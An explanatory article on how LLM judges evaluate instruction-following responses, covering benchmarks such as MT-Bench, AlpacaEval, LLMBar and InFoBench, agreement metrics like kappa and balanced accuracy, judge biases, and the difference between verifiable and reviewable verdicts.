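# LLM judges for instruction following: how their verdicts are made and whether people can check them

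## How does an LLM judge work, and what does checking its verdict mean?

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another language model. It receives an instruction, a response and usually some criteria, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two responses, or a yes or no. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots, compare versions of a model during development and select good responses for training. The method is only a few years old, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey, describes it as the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks, mostly in English. The survey's keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, matched 650 papers as of November 2025.

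Many of the responses that judges score come from instruction-following models. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) as it would appear on a web page. Given a request, it may answer or write more requests of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to do what the user asks instead. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers then trained a second model to predict those rankings and tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model predicted people would rank highly. They tested the result mainly by having people compare outputs. These raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3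 with 175 billion.

Human ratings of this kind cost money and time, and every new version of a model needs fresh ones. Formulas are cheaper, but the established ones suit the task badly. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for judges, includes, for example, an instruction to write two grammatically correct sentences using valid words and no letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence follows the rule, but "near", "lone" and "tree" in the second break it.

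BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics, measure how many words and word sequences an output shares with a reference answer written in advance. Suppose the reference is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops past a lazy dog." The response matches it in ten of thirteen words, so it would score well even though the other three words break the rule. "Rain is falling. My cat naps indoors" satisfies the whole instruction but shares no words with the reference. Overlap with one reference is weak evidence of quality when the instruction is open-ended, because such instructions have many good answers.

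### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

In 2023 several groups tried the remaining option, letting a strong language model do the rating. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and gave it its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. In one, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first-turn questions, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed 81% of the time.

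That comparison did much to make LLM judges respectable. But when ties are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans. The researchers also counted as ties the cases where GPT-4 changed its preference when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4 still agrees with humans about as often as they agree with each other, but that standard is agreement in fewer than two cases in three.

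*AlpacaEval*, released the same year by Li, Zhang and colleagues, pairs each response of the model under test with a fixed reference model's response to the same instruction, and a judge chooses the better one. The idea caught on because it was fast and cheap. According to the project's documentation, a thousand comparisons cost $13.60 and took about 24 minutes with GPT-4, compared with $300 and roughly ten hours with crowd workers. The documentation advises against using the tool for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. The project's public ranking page, *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, adds that the instructions are mainly simple and that the test does not cover safety.

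### One judging call, step by step

A judging call starts with a text prompt. The MT-Bench template for scoring a single answer opens with a request to act as an impartial judge. It then lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), followed by the question and the answer. The list includes nothing about the letter "e", or even about obeying the instruction, so a judge scoring the pond-and-fox response with this template would have to infer from the question that letters matter. The template that Lee and colleagues use instead lists the three requirements, with instructions to judge each one independently and to give no credit for fluency or style where a response violates a requirement.

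Some calls also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues added one because GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to math problems it could solve itself. In one example, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90, and one of the two answers being compared gives the total as $295. GPT-4 listed the three correct amounts, added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When asked the question alone, it gave the right total, $280. On ten such problems, each presented in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers added that solution to the judging prompt. A reference would help much less with the instruction about the letter "e", because it would show only one of countless ways to comply.

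The judge then generates its output, which in the MT-Bench templates is a short explanation, called the rationale, followed by the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Zheng and colleagues count the rationale among the main advantages of LLM judges, although it may not name the factors that determined the verdict. Asking for a rationale also does not always improve verdicts. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested judges built on open models of the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and found that asking for an explanation, or for the judge's own answer to the instruction, lowered agreement with human preferences. This seems to conflict with the mathematics result, possibly because much of what people ask chatbots has no solution that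 the judge could work out first.

A program then parses the output by searching for the verdict and discarding the rest. The MT-Bench scoring template requires a number in double square brackets so that the program can find it. Salinas and colleagues compared five output formats, including a letter for the better response, a scale from "much better" to "comparable", and a mark from 0 to 10 for each of the two responses. The choice of format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and the pair of marks worked best. If the judge doesn't produce the required format, the program can't read a verdict. When Lee and colleagues rearranged their prompt without changing its content, the small model Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5% of its verdicts, or 27.6% if unreadable outputs are also counted as changes.

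Finally the program averages. An MT-Bench score is the mean of 160 ratings, one for each turn of each of the 80 questions, and on this scale GPT-4 had 8.99 out of 10 in 2023 and the base model LLaMA-13B had 2.61. AlpacaEval reports a win rate. If the verdict on instruction *i* is *v<sub>i</sub>* = 1 when the judge prefers the tested model and 0 when it prefers the reference model, the win rate over *N* instructions is

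(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*,

with one half for two identical responses. The program also shuffles the order of the two responses, because judges tend to favour a position.

Averaging can hide many wrong verdicts. Salinas and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge and compared its ranking of 26 models with a ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. On individual pairs of responses, with ties allowed, the same judge and prompt matched the human choice only half the time, while random guessing would match it a third of the time. Errors that favour no particular model cancel out over hundreds of instructions, so a leaderboard can be roughly right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. An accurate leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the judge was right about whether a particular response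 followed its instruction.

"GPT-4 as a judge" is therefore an incomplete description. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge as a combination of a base model and an evaluation protocol, the procedure for prompting the model for verdicts. The study combines 25 open models with 15 protocols to get 375 judges. Salinas and colleagues get 4,480 by varying the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and whether the judge sees each pair in one order or both.

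### Scores, preferences and yes-or-no answers

Scoring one response at a time is practical for many models because each response needs only one call to the judge. But nothing defines what a score of 7 means, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to shift when the judge model changes. Comparing two responses avoids the need for a scale and can reveal small differences. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 325 for 26, which is why AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed opponent. A preference also doesn't show whether either response is good, because the judge has to name a winner or a tie even when both responses ignore the instruction.

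A yes-or-no verdict answers a narrower question, typically whether the response meets one requirement of the instruction. Many papers call a requirement a "constraint" or "criterion". Lee and colleagues also allow a third label, "partial".

The pond-and-fox response shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a judge with the MT-Bench scoring template gives it 7 out of 10, with a rationale that praises the imagery and notes that there are two sentences, as requested. This is an overall verdict, one verdict on a whole response. It might reflect a judge that missed the letter "e", or one that saw the letter and thought the failure worth three points, and the number is the same in both cases. The human annotators of MCJudgeBench gave three separate verdicts instead:

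| Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Precisely two sentences | yes |
| No letter "e" | no |
| Grammatically correct, with valid words | yes |

The three separate verdicts show where the response failed, but they don't settle how to combine them into an overall score. The response fails if only complete success counts, but scores 67% if the score is the share of requirements met. Neither rule reflects that avoiding the letter was the only hard part of the task, and that almost any two English sentences would have met the other two requirements.

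### Verifiable verdicts and reviewable verdicts

People who ask for verdicts they can check can mean two things. One is that they want to find out whether the verdict is right. A verdict is *verifiable* if someone else can establish whether it is right from the instruction, the response and any accompanying evidence. The "no" on the letter "e" is verifiable because a reader can see the word "tree" in the response, without needing a rationale, a log or knowledge of which model produced the verdict.

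The other is to find out how the judge reached its verdict. A verdict is *reviewable* here if its record shows what the judge assessed, by which criteria and on what evidence, so that a person has something specific to contest. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take this idea from English administrative law, under which courts oversee decisions by public bodies. The courts generally examine how a decision was made, not whether it was right. They check whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether there was an appearance of bias. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations which automate decisions about people's rights or entitlements keep records that allow the same kind of examination, from the commissioning of a system to the consequences of its decisions. They want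 the records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their readers, and they warn that indiscriminate logging can hide as much as it reveals.

The idea carries over reasonably well to LLM judges, although scoring a chatbot's sentences about a fox matters much less than deciding a housing claim, and most LLM verdicts don't affect a citizen who could go to court. The record of a judging call would hold the instruction, the response, the exact prompt with its criteria, any reference answer, the judge model's name, version and settings, its full output, and the verdict that the program extracted. The version is easy to forget, but Zheng and colleagues note that their examples come from one dated release of GPT-4 and that later releases may not reproduce them.

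A verdict can have either property without the other. A bare "no" on the letter "e" is verifiable but hardly reviewable, since nothing shows how the judge arrived at it; it could be a lucky guess. Now suppose the instruction had also asked for a calm tone. The judge answers "yes", and the record is complete: the prompt, a definition of calm, the words "still pond" as evidence, and a rationale that connects them. Another reader finds the hopping fox rather lively and says "no". The record is useful for locating the disagreement but may not settle it, because there may be no fact about the calmness of these two sentences beyond how people take them. The 7 out of 10, without its rationale, has neither property.

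In the bookseller's sum, GPT-4's rationale lists the three amounts, so a reader can redo the addition and see exactly where the verdict went wrong. Anyone can also verify the verdict from the prices in the question, but the rationale makes this quicker. Evidence that comes with a verdict often makes it easier to check without making it more likely to be correct.

The tone example illustrates the distinction between objective and subjective requirements. A requirement is objective here to the extent that competent people with the same information would end up giving the same answer, and subjective to the extent that they would keep disagreeing. Lee and colleagues sort their requirements into eight types by the kind of checking each one needs. Three types concern the surface of the text: whether certain words or symbols appear, whether counts such as the number of sentences are right, and whether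 the layout follows the instructions. These three account for about a quarter of the type labels in the set, while style, which includes tone and persona, accounts for 7%. The other types fall between the surface checks and style, and cover questions such as whether the response is the right kind of text, contains the components the user asked for, stays faithful to a source document or is factually correct.

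Factual claims also show that a question can be objective without its answer being easy to verify. The question of who coined the phrase "central dogma of molecular biology" has an objective answer, Francis Crick. But a reader who does not already know this cannot confirm it from the instruction and the response, and can verify a verdict of "correct" only if it comes with a source.

Even when the requirement is to avoid the letter "e", people can agree on the facts and disagree about the label. The response contains four e's, all in the second sentence. Lee and colleagues reserve "partial" for cases with clear evidence that a response satisfies a requirement in part, and somebody could argue that one sentence out of two without an "e" qualifies. The annotators chose "no". They apparently read the requirement as all or nothing, because the benchmark also contains a paraphrase in which the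 sunlight "shimmers", so that both sentences contain an "e", and the label stays the same. That is surely the sensible reading. But a judge that answered "partial" could have the facts right and still be marked wrong, because it applied "partial" more loosely than the annotators did.

### Gold labels, kappa and balanced accuracy

To measure how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are reference answers that usually come from human annotators. They call this meta-evaluation. In the running example, the gold labels are yes, no, yes. A judge that returns yes, yes, yes gets two of three right, an accuracy of 67%, but misses the only failure.

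Gold labels are less reliable when the annotators behind them disagree. Of the four human-labelled datasets that Liu and colleagues use, the one from MT-Bench has an agreement rate of 81%. Another has 100%, but only because it leaves out every case on which annotators disagreed, and so removes the cases that people found hard. In AlpacaEval, the gold label is the majority preference of several crowd workers. GPT-4 matched it on 69.2% of instructions, while a single crowd worker matched the majority of the other three on 65.7%. A rule that always picks the longer response reaches 62.2%. In the documentation's breakdown, GPT-4's advantage over a single person is only that its answers vary less from run to run. The answer it usually gives still differs from the human majority on about 28% of instructions.

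Raw agreement has a further defect: some of it comes for free. Two raters who toss coins over a pair of responses will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. With *p<sub>o</sub>* for the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* for the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

κ is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 85% of the cases without ties, and chance would give 50%, so κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Two human raters agreed on 81%, which gives κ = 0.62.

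In Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two raters, the chance term depends on how often each rater uses each label. Of the 653 gold labels in MCJudgeBench, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A judge that always answers "yes" would therefore agree with 85% of them. The agreement expected by chance is also exactly that share, so the judge's kappa is zero. This judge is useless, even though its raw agreement matches that of a useful judge on MT-Bench. Three human annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instances, and kappa for each pair of annotators was between 0.81 and 0.93, so the benchmark's gold labels are fairly reliable.

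Balanced accuracy deals with the same problem in a different way. It takes the accuracy within each class of gold label separately and then averages the classes, so that the common class cannot dominate. The judge that always answers "yes" has 100% on yes, 0% on no and 0% on partial, and its balanced accuracy is 33%. Compare an invented judge that gets 500 of the 555 yes labels right, 40 of the 65 no labels and 10 of the 33 partial ones. Its plain accuracy is 84%, a shade below that of the judge that reads nothing. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of 90%, 62% and 30%, which is 61%. (Lee and colleagues report a related measure, macro-F1, which also averages over the classes and in addition penalises false alarms.)

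Balanced accuracy is the more useful figure for anyone using a judge to find failures, but it depends heavily on the few cases in the rare classes. Each partial label moves this judge's balanced accuracy by one percentage point, while each yes label moves it by 0.06 points. Partial is also the least clear-cut label, and Lee and colleagues concede that annotators can find it hard to tell from yes or no in borderline cases.

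## How reliable is a single overall verdict?

Better language models have not brought LLM judges much closer to human preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five newer judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. With a minimal prompt, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 58% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 66% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), no better than GPT-4's in 2023. The labels are probably part of the reason, because people disagree so often on these comparisons that a better judge can score only slightly higher. A sharper test needs pairs in which people can agree on why one response is better.

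### Responses that read well but miss the instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a test, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It contains 419 instructions, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the task with an instruction to find the most common word in a sentence that ends "from a spiritual perspective and from a physical perspective". One response lists "from", "a" and "perspective", which each appear twice. The other says in a full sentence that the most common word is "humans" and that it appears twice. The second response sounds more like an answer, but "humans" appears only once.

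Of the 419 pairs, 100 form the "natural" set, which comes from existing preference data that the researchers checked and edited. The other 319 are adversarial. For the largest group of these, the researchers found a similar instruction with a different meaning and used a polished answer to it as the incorrect response, so the better-written response answers a question the user did not ask. They kept only pairs on which judges built on ChatGPT chose the wrong response at least half the time. Two experts who had not built the set labelled 80 of the pairs and agreed on 94% of them.

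With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the natural pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a few general rules, such as prioritising how faithfully a response follows the instruction, raised the adversarial figure to 80.8%. The best prompt, which also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and answer beforehand, reached 82.8%. Adding a request for written reasoning to the rules lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favoured the better-looking response even more strongly.

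These figures are out of date. In Liu and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 88.6% on the adversarial set. The warning about reasoning is also dated. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Soumik found that requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and lowered accuracy for none of the other four judges. These numbers are not comparable with those from 2023, because Soumik does not separate natural from adversarial pairs and lets judges answer "tie", which is never correct on LLMBar. Still, the best of these judges was wrong on about one pair in eight, even though experts rarely disagree on this set.

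### Does the model or the protocol matter more?

REIFE, by Liu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to separate the effect of the model from that of the protocol. It tests 25 open models with 15 protocols on both LLMBar sets, MT-Bench and a set of summaries written to specific instructions, and averages accuracy over both orders of each pair. Averaged over protocols, the models range from 50.3% (Gemma 2B, about the same as guessing) to 84.2% (Llama 3.1 405B). Averaged over models, the protocols range only from 60.8% to 67.9%. The ranking of the models also hardly depends on the protocol, since the ranking under the simplest one has a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking averaged over all 15.

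In the simplest protocol, the judge follows a few rules to pick the better response, and its accuracy is 66.2%. Seven others beat it by small but statistically significant margins. The best has the judge analyse each response alone before comparing them. Most of the rest give the judge something to compare the responses with, such as a reference answer or criteria written for the particular instruction. Staging a debate between several copies of the model, or listing fine-grained differences, took more computation and lowered accuracy by three to four points.

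The effect of a protocol also depends on the test. When the judge wrote its own reference answer, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 57.5% on the adversarial pairs but fell from 70.7% to 69.4% on MT-Bench. This may explain why Salinas and colleagues found that the judge's own answer lowered agreement with human preferences. Comparing the responses on several general aspects in separate calls gave the best accuracy on MT-Bench (72.5%) but one of the worst on the adversarial pairs (42.3%). A polished response that ignores the instruction can presumably still win on an aspect such as fluency.

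The protocol matters as well as the model. The spread between models is wide partly because the study includes small models that few people would choose as judges. The five best models lie within six points of each other, about the same as the spread between protocols. A poor prompt can also greatly lower a strong judge's score. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the adversarial pairs with the simplest protocol and 70.2% with the prompt that AlpacaEval uses.

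### Agreement on other tasks

A judge that does well on instruction following may do badly elsewhere. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human labels. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs and 0.58 on the adversarial ones, but it averaged 0.28 over all the datasets with categorical labels. On three sets of safety ratings, its kappa was between −0.20 and −0.24, which means it agreed with people less often than expected by chance.

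The low figures partly reflect disagreement among the human raters. On the largest of those safety sets, a single human rater's kappa with the pooled human label is only 0.27. Models also sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers replaced unusable outputs with random verdicts, which pushes kappa towards zero. But the models' agreement with people is also uneven on tasks where people agree well with each other, and no model was best at everything. On graded scales, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features.

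Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) removed most of the subjectivity by having judges mark quiz answers against reference answers. Their study is also called *Judging the Judges* but is unrelated to Soumik's. On Scott's pi, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, individual human markers scored 0.96 against the majority, while the best judges scored 0.88 against human marks. Even the best judges gave some models total scores up to five points away from the human scores. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could be more than ten points off.

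A judge can catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" and "Mary" where the question asked for particular Tudor monarchs. Thakur and colleagues also found that most judges tend to mark an answer correct when uncertain. A response that follows most of an instruction poses a similar problem to a vague answer, because the judge has to detect what is missing.

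### Position

A judge reads two responses in sequence, and its verdict can depend on which comes first. To measure this, researchers present each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict reverses. Some reversals are harmless noise on close calls. A judge that ignores position and picks response X with probability *p* each time will contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four older families of open models, and in 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge. Noise alone cannot produce such rates, so position must have decided many of the verdicts.

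Newer judges are more consistent when the order of the two responses is swapped. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 87% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B on 84% and gpt-oss-120b on 80%. The order therefore still changed the verdict on 13% to 20% of pairs. Soumik concludes that position bias is negligible in current models, but bases this on pairs of identical responses, where the judge can answer "tie".

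The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used on GPT-4, is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops a judge from favoring a response because of its position, but it also turns correct verdicts into ties. The swap raised agreement by one to five points for all five of Soumik's judges on MT-Bench, where people often call ties themselves. It lowered accuracy for all five on LLMBar, where one response is always better, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% to 62%.

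Zeng and colleagues had the judge reread its two conflicting arguments and make a final decision. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both orders of the responses on 96% of adversarial pairs, up from 91% with the rules alone, but its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

### Length

Longer responses often contain more, and people tend to prefer them too, so length is a reasonable clue to quality until developers start to exploit it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the model that serves as AlpacaEval's fixed opponent, which by definition has a 50% win rate against itself. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

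Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length. For a tested model *m* and an instruction *x*, it predicts the judge's preference as

P(*m* wins) = logistic(*a<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>m</sub>* · tanh(Δ/σ) + *c<sub>m</sub>* · *g<sub>x</sub>*).

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and *g<sub>x</sub>* is the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and tanh limits the effect of very large length differences. The program fits the coefficients *a<sub>m</sub>*, *b<sub>m</sub>* and *c<sub>m</sub>* to the judge's verdicts, then sets Δ to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

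After this correction, the same change of prompt moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested, so some room for manipulation remains. A more basic limit is that the regression corrects the average but not individual verdicts, so it can't show whether length decided a particular comparison.

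Length bias now favors longer responses in some models and shorter ones in others. Soumik paired responses with versions nearly three times as long that added no new facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the longer response always wins. The table also shows the same measure for formatting, comparing identical content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type).

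| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

When Soumik instead cut good answers to 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. So they can detect missing content, even though three of them also reward padding.

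### Formatting and fake citations

A preference for markdown might be sensible if people find it easier to read. Two annotators who compared a small sample of 30 of Soumik's pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Formatting matters much less when one answer is plainly wrong. Yin and colleagues professionally formatted wrong solutions to mathematics problems and left the correct ones in plain text, and their three judges still chose correctly at least 91% of the time. Fabricated citations misled the judges more often. When the researchers added invented studies and institutions to false answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer in 79% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 71% and Gemma 4 in 51%, which is no better than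 guessing.

Adding a warning about false authority to the judge's prompt raised these figures to 91%, 83% and 75%. Having the judge criticise its own first verdict helped less. When Claude did this, it often identified a citation as fabricated but still called its verdict unbiased, and it corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. The warning may have worked by making the judge suspicious of all citations, since only the false answers in this test carried them. Users might not want such a judge to mark a well-sourced report.

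### A judge's own outputs

A judge may pick its own responses because they are better, so counting how often it does so can overstate self-preference. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a gold judgment of the response from the score that the judge gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even with a gold standard, uncertainty can be mistaken for self-preference. A judge's preference for its own response counts as bias when that response was worse, and such cases tend to involve hard tasks, where the judge may be unsure about any response, whoever wrote it.

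To test this, they replaced the judge's bad response with an equally bad one from another model, and counted only the judge's extra support for its own response as self-preference. In reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. More of the effect remained in some larger models. On AlpacaEval responses, Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own inferior response with an average probability of 22.3%, of which 11.9 percentage points remained after the correction.

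In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared responses of about equal quality and found that some current models favour their own responses while others favour those of other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for responses by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Of 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three did neither. These results are weakened by defining "equal quality" as equal scores from two other LLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although three human experts' groupings matched this classification on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. Making the judge choose separately on five aspects and take the majority reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

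A different model may still be a biased judge if it belongs to the same family as the model it is judging. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same responses and found that it was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge and the response came from the same model family. Familiarity seems to explain part of this. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, and accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. For scale, they used the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.1 points, so the choice of judge could plausibly reorder them.

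### Why an overall verdict is hard to review

A judge might get the instruction about the most common word wrong by preferring the response whose answer is "humans". A reader can count the words to confirm the mistake but cannot tell why the judge made it, just as a reader cannot tell why the pond-and-fox response got 7 out of 10. The judge may have misread the instruction as a demand for exactly one word, failed to count, or counted correctly but valued a complete sentence above a correct answer. The fix would be a clearer instruction in the first case, a more capable judge in the second, and a rule about what matters most in the third.

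The reader can run tests such as swapping the order of the responses or giving them the same format. If the verdict changes, position or formatting influenced it. If it doesn't change, all three explanations remain possible. A rationale might settle the question if it accurately states what drove the verdict, but many evaluations don't require one. Bavaresco and colleagues, for instance, told their judges not to explain their answers.

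Recording a tie when the two orders produce conflicting verdicts does not help this reader either. A tie is even harder to contest, because the judge has not chosen a response.

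## How can a verdict be split into separate aspects and requirements?

Researchers have split the overall verdict in two main ways to make it easier to interpret. In aspect scoring, the judge scores general qualities, such as accuracy or conciseness, that apply to almost any response. In checklist designs, someone turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions, roughly one for each thing the user asked for, and the judge answers them.

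### Scoring general aspects

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) splits the verdict into five aspects: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The judge's prompt contains the instruction, the response and a multiple-choice question about one aspect, with options worth 1 to 5 points. Two groups of crowd workers answered the same questions about responses from four models, so the researchers could compare their answers with those of two LLM judges from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

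On individual responses, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one group's scores and 0.56 with the other's, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. Claude's correlations were 0.50 and 0.48. The separate scores also showed that both judges gave most responses full marks for understandability, while people gave lower scores more often, and that both judges were harsher than people on conciseness. These differences could have cancelled out in an overall score.

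A fixed list suits some instructions badly, since harmlessness matters little in a sum about book prices. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, therefore choose the aspects anew for each instruction. They define 12, which they call skills, in four groups:

- logical thinking: correctness, robustness and efficiency
- background knowledge: factuality and common sense
- problem handling: comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition (awareness of what the model can and can't answer)
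- user alignment: conciseness, readability and harmlessness

A language model picks the three most relevant skills for each instruction, and human labellers accepted 95% of these choices in a sample of 200 instructions. For each skill, the judge then receives a reference answer and a rubric, which describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. It writes a rationale and gives a score.

With this method, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.73 with human labellers' scores, compared with 0.67 when it gave one overall score. The comparison somewhat favours the finer method because the researchers measured agreement on each skill and used the overall score as the score for every skill. A single repeated score could not reflect a person's view that a response was accurate but long-winded. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the correlation was 0.45 for both methods.

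Users can also write the aspect themselves. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained an open model with 13 billion parameters to apply any rubric the user supplies, for example on whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. The user also supplies a reference answer that would deserve a 5, and the model writes feedback followed by a score. GPT-4 generated the training data, which cover 1,000 rubrics and contain 20,000 responses for each of the five scores, so that the model would not learn to favour one score.

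On 45 test cases, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with human scores, about the same as GPT-4's (0.88) and far above GPT-3.5's (0.39). The sample was small and excluded coding and mathematics. On the MT-Bench questions, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with GPT-4's, which the researchers used as the standard.

A reviewer who has the rubric and the feedback can argue that a response fits the description of a 2 better than that of a 4. This is more specific than disputing an overall score, but often no fact would settle it. Aspect scoring also doesn't specify which score a broken requirement should lower. In the pond-and-fox response, the forbidden letter "e" might lower the score for helpfulness, completeness or comprehension, or for none of them, and the response would probably still do well on readability and conciseness. This is consistent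 with Liu and colleagues' finding that comparing responses aspect by aspect did badly on the adversarial LLMBar pairs.

### Turning the instruction into a checklist

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, wrote 2,250 yes-or-no questions for 500 instructions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Slightly shortened, its checklist is:

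1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

The judge, GPT-4 in the original study, answers the questions in order and can see its earlier answers. The rules are strict, so a single two-sentence review is enough for a "no" to question 3. The answer is also "no" if the text contains nothing that could answer the question.

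A reviewer can contest such a record by arguing that the instruction never demanded something on the list, that the judge answered a question wrongly, or that the answers should count differently in the total. Disputes over the judge's answers to questions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are usually short, because anyone can count reviews and sentences. Question 8 is harder to settle, because turning a vague requirement into a yes-or-no question doesn't make it verifiable. Qin and colleagues concede this about another of their questions, which asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful" for hotel guests.

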